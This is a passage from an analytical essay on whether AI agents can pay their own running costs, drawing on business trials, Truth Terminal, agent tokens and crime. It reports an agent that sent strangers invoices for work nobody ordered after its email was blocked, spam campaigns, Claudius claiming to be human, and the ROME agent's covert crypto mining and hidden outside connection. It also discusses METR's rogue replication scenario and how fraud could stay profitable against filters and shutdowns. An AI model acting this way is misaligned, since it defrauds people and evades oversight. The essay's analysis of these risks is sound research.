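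The record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would reach $63,000 in nearly five more years. METR's time horizon has instead grown by a roughly constant percentage, so an agent's earnings may rise more slowly than the length of task it can do. But the data cover only a short period, and a straight line can fit the early part of a curve well.

These balances don't subtract the real price of the model calls, which Andon Labs calculates for each run from the provider's token prices and plots against the score. A run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens. Those tokens would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*), or $900 to $1,500 at the $15 per million that Google charges for Gemini 4 Neon (TechRadar, *'Yes, this is a real Google Sheet'*,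 2026).

The agent also pays for the tokens it reads. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If the agent makes 4,500 calls and reads an average of 50,000 tokens each time, that adds $1,800 at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, bringing the total bill to between $4,200 and $5,800. Astra made $15,015 on top of its starting money, so it would keep at least $9,200 at these prices. GPT-5.6 Terra, in tenth place with $7,343, would keep at least $1,000. These estimates are illustrative because neither model has Fable's prices, and they would understate what the agents keep if the simulation already charges them for tokens.

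By this estimate, the best agents could already support themselves in the simulated market. They have an important advantage there, because customers come to the machine on their own. Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents operate machines at the same location, which leads to price wars.

Results look worse when the agent has to find customers. CEO-Bench, described by The Decoder, puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. After 500 simulated days, only three models had more money than they started with.

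### Project Vend before and after its redesign

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real version of the vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop that sold goods such as engraved tungsten cubes. The shop lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Staff talked Claudius into steep discounts, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

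Claudius had plenty of customers, since hundreds of people worked nearby and could message it with requests. Its main problem was poor judgement about prices. Anthropic then redesigned the system for a second phase, which it described in December 2025.

| Type of change | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes and chat with customers | Also customer records, stock records that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser |
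| Procedures | Few fixed steps | Had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer |
| Supervision | Human staff | Human staff and a second agent acting as chief executive |

Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It gave much of the credit to the procedures and thought the AI chief executive had helped little, because the executive approved most requests to treat customers leniently. If that is right, a simple rule about checking costs helped more than adding a supervisor. But the model changed at the same time, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 3.7 would have made money with the new procedures.

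The shop also depended on people. By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Andon Labs staff placed orders and restocked the machines on request for a fee, so the businesses paid for at least some of the human help.

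Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the Anthropic machine was doing so well that it had become slightly boring. After a year, he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson is judging his own company's product, and a shop can make a profit on its goods without earning enough to cover its model calls. At the reported $1 an hour for a cheap model, an agent that keeps 30 cents of every dollar in sales would need to sell $80 of goods a day to pay for those calls.

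### A shop, a café and a radio station

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude and manages two human employees. It chose the stock, interviewed the job candidates and hired painters to decorate the shop.

*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna, the AI agent running the shop, calculated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. If the $500 refers to sales and half of that goes on replacing stock, the remaining $250 covers the rent but leaves nothing for wages, so the shop would need to sell considerably more than Luna estimated.

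The lease is also too large for Luna to support alone. It comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the agent's budget, so Andon Labs carries the risk. The company says it opened the shop to learn what agents can't yet do, not to make money from retail. The losses are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could run a cheaper shop, such as a market stall, at a profit.

Luna ordered too many scented candles and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara*, a Bosnian report, adds that Luna once got the rota wrong and nobody turned up to work. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan for a job in the shop. People do the physical work and serve customers. Andon Labs legally employs them, and its staff sort out their pay if Luna cancels a shift.

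Andon Labs has extended the experiment to a café and to radio. An agent can do much more of the work itself at a radio station than at a café, where people still have to make the coffee. IntuitionLabs lists the radio project, Andon FM, among Andon Labs' tests of long-running agents.

### One agent for 24 hours

Andon Labs chose the shop's location for Luna. An online business costs much less to start, but its customers have to find it. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent called Saul ran GutCheck, a phone app that was already on sale and had 61 users. Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with agents, gave Saul $350, a computer, an email address and unlimited tokens, and told it to grow the business as much as possible.

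Saul ended with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. Saul spent $99.50 from its balance, so the other $347.50 presumably went to model calls, at about $14.50 an hour. Saul had been offering the app for $4.99 a year, so it would have needed 90 new subscribers in one day to recover the loss, even if the app store took no commission.

For most of the day, Saul looked for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and sign-in errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. But the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, and when a bot check blocked the agent, he posted the message himself.

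Saul then spent its $99.50 on 50 paid testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app, which could raise the user count but was unlikely to make money. In the last 12 hours, it changed the app's price six times and finally made the app free. This could attract users quickly but would earn nothing from them. Saul's instructions mentioned growth but didn't mention profit.

Some of the failures came from the scaffold. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs acknowledges that it hadn't tested the system properly. Saul also had trouble with a second card its builders provided. The web browser used up the computer's memory and froze Saul for three hours, an eighth of its time, and Saul didn't notice the cause.

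### Seven agents for 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs removed some of these obstacles in a larger trial, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave each of seven agents, all running different models, a computer, an email address and a bank account with $300. They also had accounts with the payment company Stripe and browsing tools that could get past CAPTCHAs. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now", and each agent had 72 hours.

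| | All seven agents | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $2,100 | $300 |
| Spent from bank accounts | $360 | $51 |
| Model calls | about $2,800 | about $400 |
| Income from other people | $0 | $0 |

Model calls made up nearly 90% of the cost. If the average agent had paid for them from its own account, it would have run out of money after about two days. But free model calls wouldn't have made the businesses profitable, because the businesses had no income. One agent, running on Grok 4.5, received $5 that it had paid itself.

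Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and bought 76 views of their advertisements. This brought in 11 genuine visitors and no users, far too few for an agent to learn whether its offer was good. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol offered to improve a landing page within 48 hours and got no replies to its first 20 messages. Other agents spent much of the trial asleep, and the one running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. A new business with no customers usually has plenty to do, though sleeping can make sense for an agent that pays for its own tokens and has no work.

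Several of the emails were spam. The Grok agent collected addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work, then offered to rewrite their CVs. Some recipients told it to stop, and one started a public thread asking whether others were getting the same messages. An agent that behaved like this for months would probably lose its email account and any reputation it had.

The agent running on Qwen 3.8 built a service called CodeProbe that checked the quality of public software projects, and it sent free reports to their owners. When its email providers blocked it, it found that Stripe would email an invoice to anyone, and it sent 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, to people who hadn't ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

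A trial that counts only money received can be misleading, as those invoices show. They averaged $247, so two people paying by mistake would have brought in $494, more than the average cost of running an agent for three days, including model calls. The agent would have looked self-supporting until the victims asked for their money back.

CodeProbe may have had some value. One developer told his followers that he found a free report useful, though the agent had offered it in exchange for the mention. If the agent had spent its time persuading people like him to pay $49, it would have needed ten sales to cover its costs.

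### Fifteen businesses in about three days

Andon Labs let agents choose their own business ideas in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a competition to make the most profit in the real world. Five agents used models from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and five from Google, and all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model developer | Total sales | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
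| OpenAI | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Google | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

The OpenAI agents lost the least money and sold nothing. All 15 agents lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. Ranking by profit therefore partly rewards agents for not trying. One bad result also has a large effect on the average of a group of five. Same Day Funeral Programs, a business run by an Anthropic agent, made two sales and lost $503. Without it, the Anthropic agents' average loss would be about $128.

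SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, reports that each agent started with $1,000 and had 77 hours, and that the models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But the summaries contain mistakes. One gives $256 as the largest loss, although that is the average loss for the Google agents. Another says that only the Claude agents earned revenue, while Andon Labs lists one sale by ClearLoad, a business run by a Google agent.

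The same summary puts the Claude agents' revenue at $698. If that is right, they took in about $63 per sale. Their combined losses were $1,013, so they must have spent $1,711, or about $156 per sale. They would have needed about two and a half times as much revenue to break even, assuming the extra sales added no costs.

The losses probably leave out most of the cost of the model calls. Exhibit Volume, an OpenAI agent's business, lost $18 over 77 hours, or 23 cents an hour, which is less than a quarter of the reported cost of running even a cheap model. An agent could keep its model costs that low only if it was inactive most of the time. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, model calls cost an average of about $5.56 an hour per agent. At that rate, model calls would add about $430 to each loss in the competition and raise the average loss from $183 to about $610.

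Competition probably affected at least one of the businesses that made sales. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. If it sold calls from Santa, as its name suggests, it had many rivals. Planet Money's *AI is coming for Santa's job* (2026) describes how Anne Gaskell, who started selling phone calls from human Santas in 2004, worries about the many competitors now selling cheaper calls from AI Santas. Demand is high in December, but parents have no particular reason to choose a new agent's business over the others.

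### Agents with public ledgers

Some builders publish running accounts of a single agent's finances. Deskloom, a shop for digital products, is run by a Claude agent that started with $100. At one update it had about $72 left and had made no sales. Its builder says the AI makes all the decisions, creates the products and does the marketing. The agent is racing another that runs on Google's Gemini and also started with $100.

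An agent called Sami had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, so its earnings covered about 2% of its costs and someone else paid the rest. Some retellings nonetheless describe it as self-supporting.

Nobody has independently checked most of these accounts, and a falling bank balance may not reflect the builder's AI subscription or working time. The agents with public ledgers may also differ from the rest. A builder whose agent found a profitable niche would have good reason to keep it secret, because anyone could copy the idea with the same model, so public ledgers could make agents look less successful than they are. They could also make agents look more successful, because builders can abandon failed projects without publishing the accounts.

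### Why the businesses lost money

Most of the businesses had several problems at once. To judge which one mattered most, we can ask whether fixing each problem alone would have been enough for the business to support itself.

| Cause | Clearest example | Would fixing it alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few customers | 11 visitors and no buyers for seven agents | Only with about 65 sales at $49 to cover the $3,160 in costs |
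| Poor judgement | Claudius's early discounts | Probably, as far as the profit on goods is concerned |
| Unreliable work | Saul's three-hour freeze | No, because Saul still had no way to reach buyers |
| High running costs | $2,800 of model calls for seven agents | No, because the agents would still have lost $360 |
| Misconduct | Invoices for work nobody ordered | No, because honest agents in the same trial earned nothing either |

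Agents with customers nearby had very different problems from agents that had to find their own. Claudius could sell to people in the same office but had to learn not to give its stock away. The online agents could build websites and write sales messages, but few people saw them. This fits the view that markets set the limit, since Bottleneck Labs had already given the online agents bank accounts and a way to take payments.

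It doesn't settle the question, though, because finding customers also requires judgement. A better model might have chosen a product that people were already looking for, or contacted ten suitable buyers instead of 373 job seekers. The agents in the Million-Bench competition made 12 sales between them, so strangers will sometimes buy from a new business run by an agent. Keeping the cost of getting those sales below the revenue from them was harder.

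Misconduct often came after an honest approach failed. The Qwen agent began with free reports and turned to unrequested invoices once its emails stopped getting through. Saul bought testers after it failed to advertise. A scaffold that blocked unrequested invoices would have protected the public, but it wouldn't have helped either agent find customers.

### What three days can't show

A sound business can take more than three days to recover its startup costs. Suppose an agent spends $120 on a website and advertising, then makes $6 a day after running costs. It is still $102 short after three days, but it breaks even on day 20 and is about $2,070 ahead after a year. Another agent might be $40 ahead after three days, then have to refund its only customer the following week.

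Ten of the 15 businesses in the Million-Bench competition had no sales, but that doesn't show that nobody would ever buy from them, because sales can be slow to start. A business that averages one sale a week has about a 63% chance of making none in 77 hours.

Fifteen losses are also too few to rule out occasional successes. Even if 18% of such businesses made a profit within three days, 15 in a row would all lose money about 5% of the time. A small share of winners could make a sponsor money overall if they earned enough. In the competition, one business that made $2,600 would have covered the losses of the other 14, not counting any model costs left out of the accounts.

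A short deadline may cause some of the bad decisions. Saul cut its prices and bought testers as its 24 hours ran out. An agent that expected to trade for years would have more reason to protect its reputation and wait for replies. It would also have more time to send spam, so a longer trial could go better or worse.

The trials also don't compare agents with people. A person given $300, an email address and three days to start a business would often lose money too, especially after counting their own wages. The agents' losses are still evidence against the strongest claims that agents mainly lack access to tools and money. Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents running on recent models a computer, money and a way to take payments, and none made a genuine sale in three days.

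### What a longer trial should record

The length of a useful trial depends on how steady the income is. Suppose a business averages $5 a day in profit, but the daily result typically varies by $30 in either direction. A trial would have to run for about 280 days to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that profit from zero. Fifteen agents with equally good businesses could produce the same data in 19 days, but they would still need to trade for a few months because refunds, repeat customers and bans take time to appear.

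Model calls could make such a trial expensive. At $5.56 an hour, one agent would cost about $133 a day, or $12,000 over 90 days, and fifteen would cost $180,000. An agent on a $1-an-hour model would cost $2,160 over the same period. Agents should pay for model calls from their own accounts, because otherwise they have no financial reason to save tokens.

The accounts should separate start-up costs from running costs. An agent that is covering its weekly costs by the third month may be able to support itself from then on, even if it hasn't yet earned back what it spent on its website. Researchers should also record who each buyer is, since money from the agent itself, its builder or people it has paid to buy doesn't show demand. As in the proposed freelance trial, they should count refunds and human help as costs and note each complaint and account ban.

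Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. People could run businesses with the same money, accounts and time as the agents, which would show how hard the task is. Researchers could also buy 1,000 suitable visitors for half of the agents' websites and leave the other agents to find their own. If only the agents with bought visitors made sales, the main problem would be reaching customers. If neither group sold anything, the agents would need better products or more believable websites. The accounts should include the price of the visitors.

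## Income from patrons, tokens and crime

Most of the trial businesses found few or no buyers, but an agent can also get money from people who aren't buying useful work. Admirers may send it gifts, speculators may trade a token linked to it, and it may take money through fraud. Breaking even depends only on income and costs, so an agent could in principle do it in any of these ways. If that takes less ability than running a shop or finishing freelance projects, a weaker model might be able to support itself.

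### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts jokes and musings on the social network X, took in far more than any agent in the real-money trials. Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it in 2024. Ayrey built the bot on Llama 70B, a freely available model, and trained it further on conversations with a version of Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

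The bot's first large sum came from a patron, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z. In a public negotiation, the bot asked him for $10,000 to $15,000 for changes to the model and $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security", as quoted in Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), a sceptical account from a cryptocurrency news site, says Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey.

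In October, an anonymous developer created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, or joke cryptocurrency, based on the bot's posts. Traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into endorsing it. The coin's total value rose from $4,000 at launch to over $500 million in ten days. Other people held most of that value, but the bot's own tokens were worth over $1 million. According to a post on the blog amistrongeryet, people also kept sending the bot new memecoins, hoping it would promote them. Those gifts were closer to speculative payments for advertising than to donations.

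It isn't clear how much of this the bot caused. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) credits the bot's promotion with raising the value of its GOAT tokens, while the blog post describes the episode as more about cryptocurrency speculation than AI. Andreessen's attention had already made the bot famous, and traders had their own reasons to spread a story about an AI millionaire.

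Ayrey controlled the bot's wallet and said he would move it to a trust or something similar, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also said the bot wrote all its own posts, though he told CIP that he selected among branches of its output. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reports that Armstrong offered the bot a separate wallet in October, when Ayrey was still managing the existing one.

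In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he and a finance committee had agreed to sell some of the bot's holdings of another memecoin to an anonymous buyer. Part of the proceeds was used to buy more GOAT. The foundation could also hire staff and buy computing hardware, and its stated long-term aim was to make the bot autonomous. Truth Terminal was still at Level 1 because people held its money and decided how to spend it.

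The bot also needed help with simple tasks. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* describes how the bot, when it tried to register a domain name, needed Ayrey's security codes and then a person to resolve a fault with the registrar. Before anyone fixed it, a thief reportedly took over the site and used it to steal from the bot's followers.

### How long a windfall lasts

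A gift counts as income only in the week it arrives, and after that it is savings that the agent spends down. Running an agent on a cheap model reportedly costs $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. At that rate, Andreessen's $50,000 would last nearly six years, and $1 million would last 114 years.

A large enough gift could provide a permanent income. At 4% interest, $219,000 yields $8,760 a year, which would pay for the agent indefinitely if prices stayed the same. An agent that held such an account would have no continuing sponsor, and it would need hardly any ability except to avoid spending the principal.

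But the bot's million was in tokens, whose value can collapse. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied cryptocurrency projects that present themselves as AI investment agents, and found that the agents' tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. A fall of that size would reduce $1 million in tokens to $70,000. That would last eight years at $1 an hour, but the interest would cover only about a third of the cost.

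Yu and colleagues put Truth Terminal's assets at $17,485 in November 2025, enough to last two years, though the foundation may have held more elsewhere. They calculate that its treasury had made a loss by February 2026. Their method treats a gift of tokens as a purchase at that day's price, so the loss may just be a fall in the tokens' value after they were given.

### Tokens as a source of income

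Developers have copied the financial side of Truth Terminal on a large scale. On one platform alone, Virtuals Protocol, they had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, each with its own token. A token's price can be a misleading guide to how much money its agent has, as the table shows for four of the agents that Yu and colleagues studied. The last column assumes costs of $1 an hour.

| Agent | Peak value of all its tokens | Peak value of its treasury | How long the treasury would last |
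|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | $2.7 billion | $23 million | 2,600 years |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $172,000 | 20 years |
| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,500 | 3 years |
| Axelrod | $23 million | $2,244 | 3 months |

The agents could not have spent the full value of these treasuries. Much of the money was in small tokens whose price would fall if an agent sold many of them, and some belonged to investors. By November 2025, Eliza's treasury had shrunk to about $139,000.

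Very few agents do as well as Eliza, which accounted for over 80% of the combined peak value of the tokens studied. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that, among 13 projects with listed tokens, Virtuals' own token made up about 90% of the total value, while most tokens for individual applications were worth under $1 million.

When income is this uneven, an agent can meet the break-even condition and still be very likely to go bankrupt. Suppose launching a token costs $5, and one launch in 5,000 brings in $50,000. The average income is $10 per launch, so the agent more than breaks even on average. But an agent with $50 can afford only ten launches, which gives it a 0.2% chance of success. A sponsor who gave $50 each to 500 such agents could expect one to succeed and the other 499 to go bankrupt. The successful agent might then survive for years, although it was no more capable than the others.

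The money also comes from people who may not pay again, since buyers who lose money on one agent's token have less reason to buy the next. By February 2026, holders of the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million across 925,323 wallets, and 62% of the wallets had lost money.

An agent that invests its money might have a steadier income than one that issues tokens, but investing is highly competitive. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which most agents built on language models did worse over four months than buying and holding the same shares. The team behind ElizaOS, the software that runs Eliza, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Another study they cite found that the design of the system affected profits more than the choice of model, which suggests that scaffolds may matter more here than in coding. Still, at a return of 10% a year, an agent with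 $50 makes $5, and it would need $87,600 to pay running costs of $8,760.

It is also unclear whether software makes the trades. Only three of the ten projects in Yu and colleagues' survey actively traded pooled funds. Even where the wallets were public, the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent or a person started a given transaction.

### Living on small donations

Small, regular donations depend less on luck. An agent that runs continuously at $1 an hour costs $720 a month, so it needs 144 patrons who each give $5. An agent that runs only occasionally needs far fewer. The average iLands agent uses about $7 of platform credits a month, so two such patrons would cover its bill at the platform's subsidised prices. Quite weak models can write posts that a few people enjoy, so donations could lower the threshold for an agent that is cheap to run.

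Agents seeking patrons compete for attention even when they don't compete on price. One agent that writes about its life may be interesting enough to pay for, but a reader who gets similar emails from six agents in two days will probably ignore most of them. Talk of earning money is already common on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) places about 18% of the discussion it analysed under a theme of minting tokens, reading markets and seeking profit. One agent wrote, "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills". The second agent to do so will interest patrons less than the first, and if thousands make the same appeal, patrons will have little reason to choose any one of them.

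### Whether crime is easier

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) made an early argument that crime could sustain AI agents. In its scenario, capable models escape their developers' control, for example through theft, and agents built on them earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $1 an hour per agent, $200 million would pay for about 23,000 agents running all year. But the 5% share is an assumption rather than a measurement of what any agent has earned.

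Fraud can be profitable at a success rate that would ruin an honest seller. Suppose each attempt costs an agent 20 cents and one in 1,000 brings in $500. The agent earns an average of 50 cents per attempt, so it makes a profit even though 99.9% of its attempts fail. Agent A, by contrast, needs to succeed 75% of the time, and each failure hurts its reputation. A fraudster doesn't need satisfied customers, a good record or a product worth buying, so crime avoids some of the market barriers that honest agents face and may require less skill.

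Defences can remove that profit. If banks and police recover half of the money, the average income falls to 25 cents, which still covers the cost. If filters block nine attempts in ten, the average income falls to 5 cents and the agent loses money. Filters also improve as victims report attacks, so the agent must keep changing its methods, which takes more ability than repeating one that once worked.

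A criminal agent also has to survive attempts to shut it down. Suppose its host closes its account every ten days on average, and each time the agent loses a $50 balance and pays $10 to start again elsewhere. These losses add $6 a day to its daily model costs of $24. The agent also needs a copy or backup that can restart without help, which is a Level 3 ability. Honest work at Level 2 doesn't require that, so crime may make it easier for an agent to earn money but harder to keep operating.

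Cryptocurrency only partly protects a criminal agent's money. Qu and colleagues stressed in 2026 that no bank can freeze the agent's wallet, but police can seize the computer that holds the wallet's key, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze those coins. Providers of the best models also look for misuse and close the accounts involved. A criminal agent might therefore have to run a freely downloadable model on its own server, and those models are usually less capable.

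The strongest rivals of an agent living off crime would be human criminals, who can use the same models and also have accomplices, bank accounts and experience. Criminals compete for the same victims rather than on price, and those victims become more cautious each time they are targeted. But an agent needs only enough to cover its costs, so it could keep going on takings too small to interest a person. No case described here shows an agent doing so for long enough to pay its own bills. One trial agent sent invoices for work nobody had ordered. Nobody paid them, but they show that an agent may try dishonest methods without being instructed to.

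### The mining attempt in training

An agent called ROME tried to get resources illicitly while its developers were still training it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes ROME as a model that does multi-step work such as programming and learns by acting in isolated test environments. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn newly issued coins) and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. Security alarms alerted the researchers, who said no prompt had asked for either action. They then tightened the restrictions and changed the training.

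The case is evidence that training can lead an agent to try to acquire resources without being asked, but not that an agent can support itself. Axios reports no income and doesn't suggest that the agent used any coins to pay for its own operation. The developers paid for the computing throughout.

Free computing also makes mining look more profitable than it is. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour to rent and mines 20 cents' worth of coins in that time. An agent that pays the rent loses $1.80 an hour. An agent that uses the machine without permission gains 20 cents an hour, but the owner pays the $2, so the agent isn't covering its own costs. Even if it kept the coins, it would need five such machines to pay for a model that costs $1 an hour.

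### What a weak agent's income can prove

The CIP interview compares Truth Terminal's reasoning to a toddler's, yet the bot's tokens were worth more than $1 million. The seven agents in the 72-hour trial ran on much better models and earned nothing from strangers. Income is therefore a poor measure of general capability. Truth Terminal was good only at writing posts that people wanted to share, and a famous investor and a crowd of speculators happened to be paying attention.

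A source of income lowers the capability threshold only if other agents of similar ability can use it too. Truth Terminal's windfall does not meet this condition, and neither do most tokens, because their rewards depend on luck and on buyers who are likely to lose money. Small donations come closer, but only for agents that cost little to run, and only while there are few of them. Crime seems most likely to lower the threshold on a large scale, since it can be profitable even at very low success rates. The evidence for this is still limited to calculations, because neither METR's analysis nor the mining case includes an agent that paid its costs through crime.
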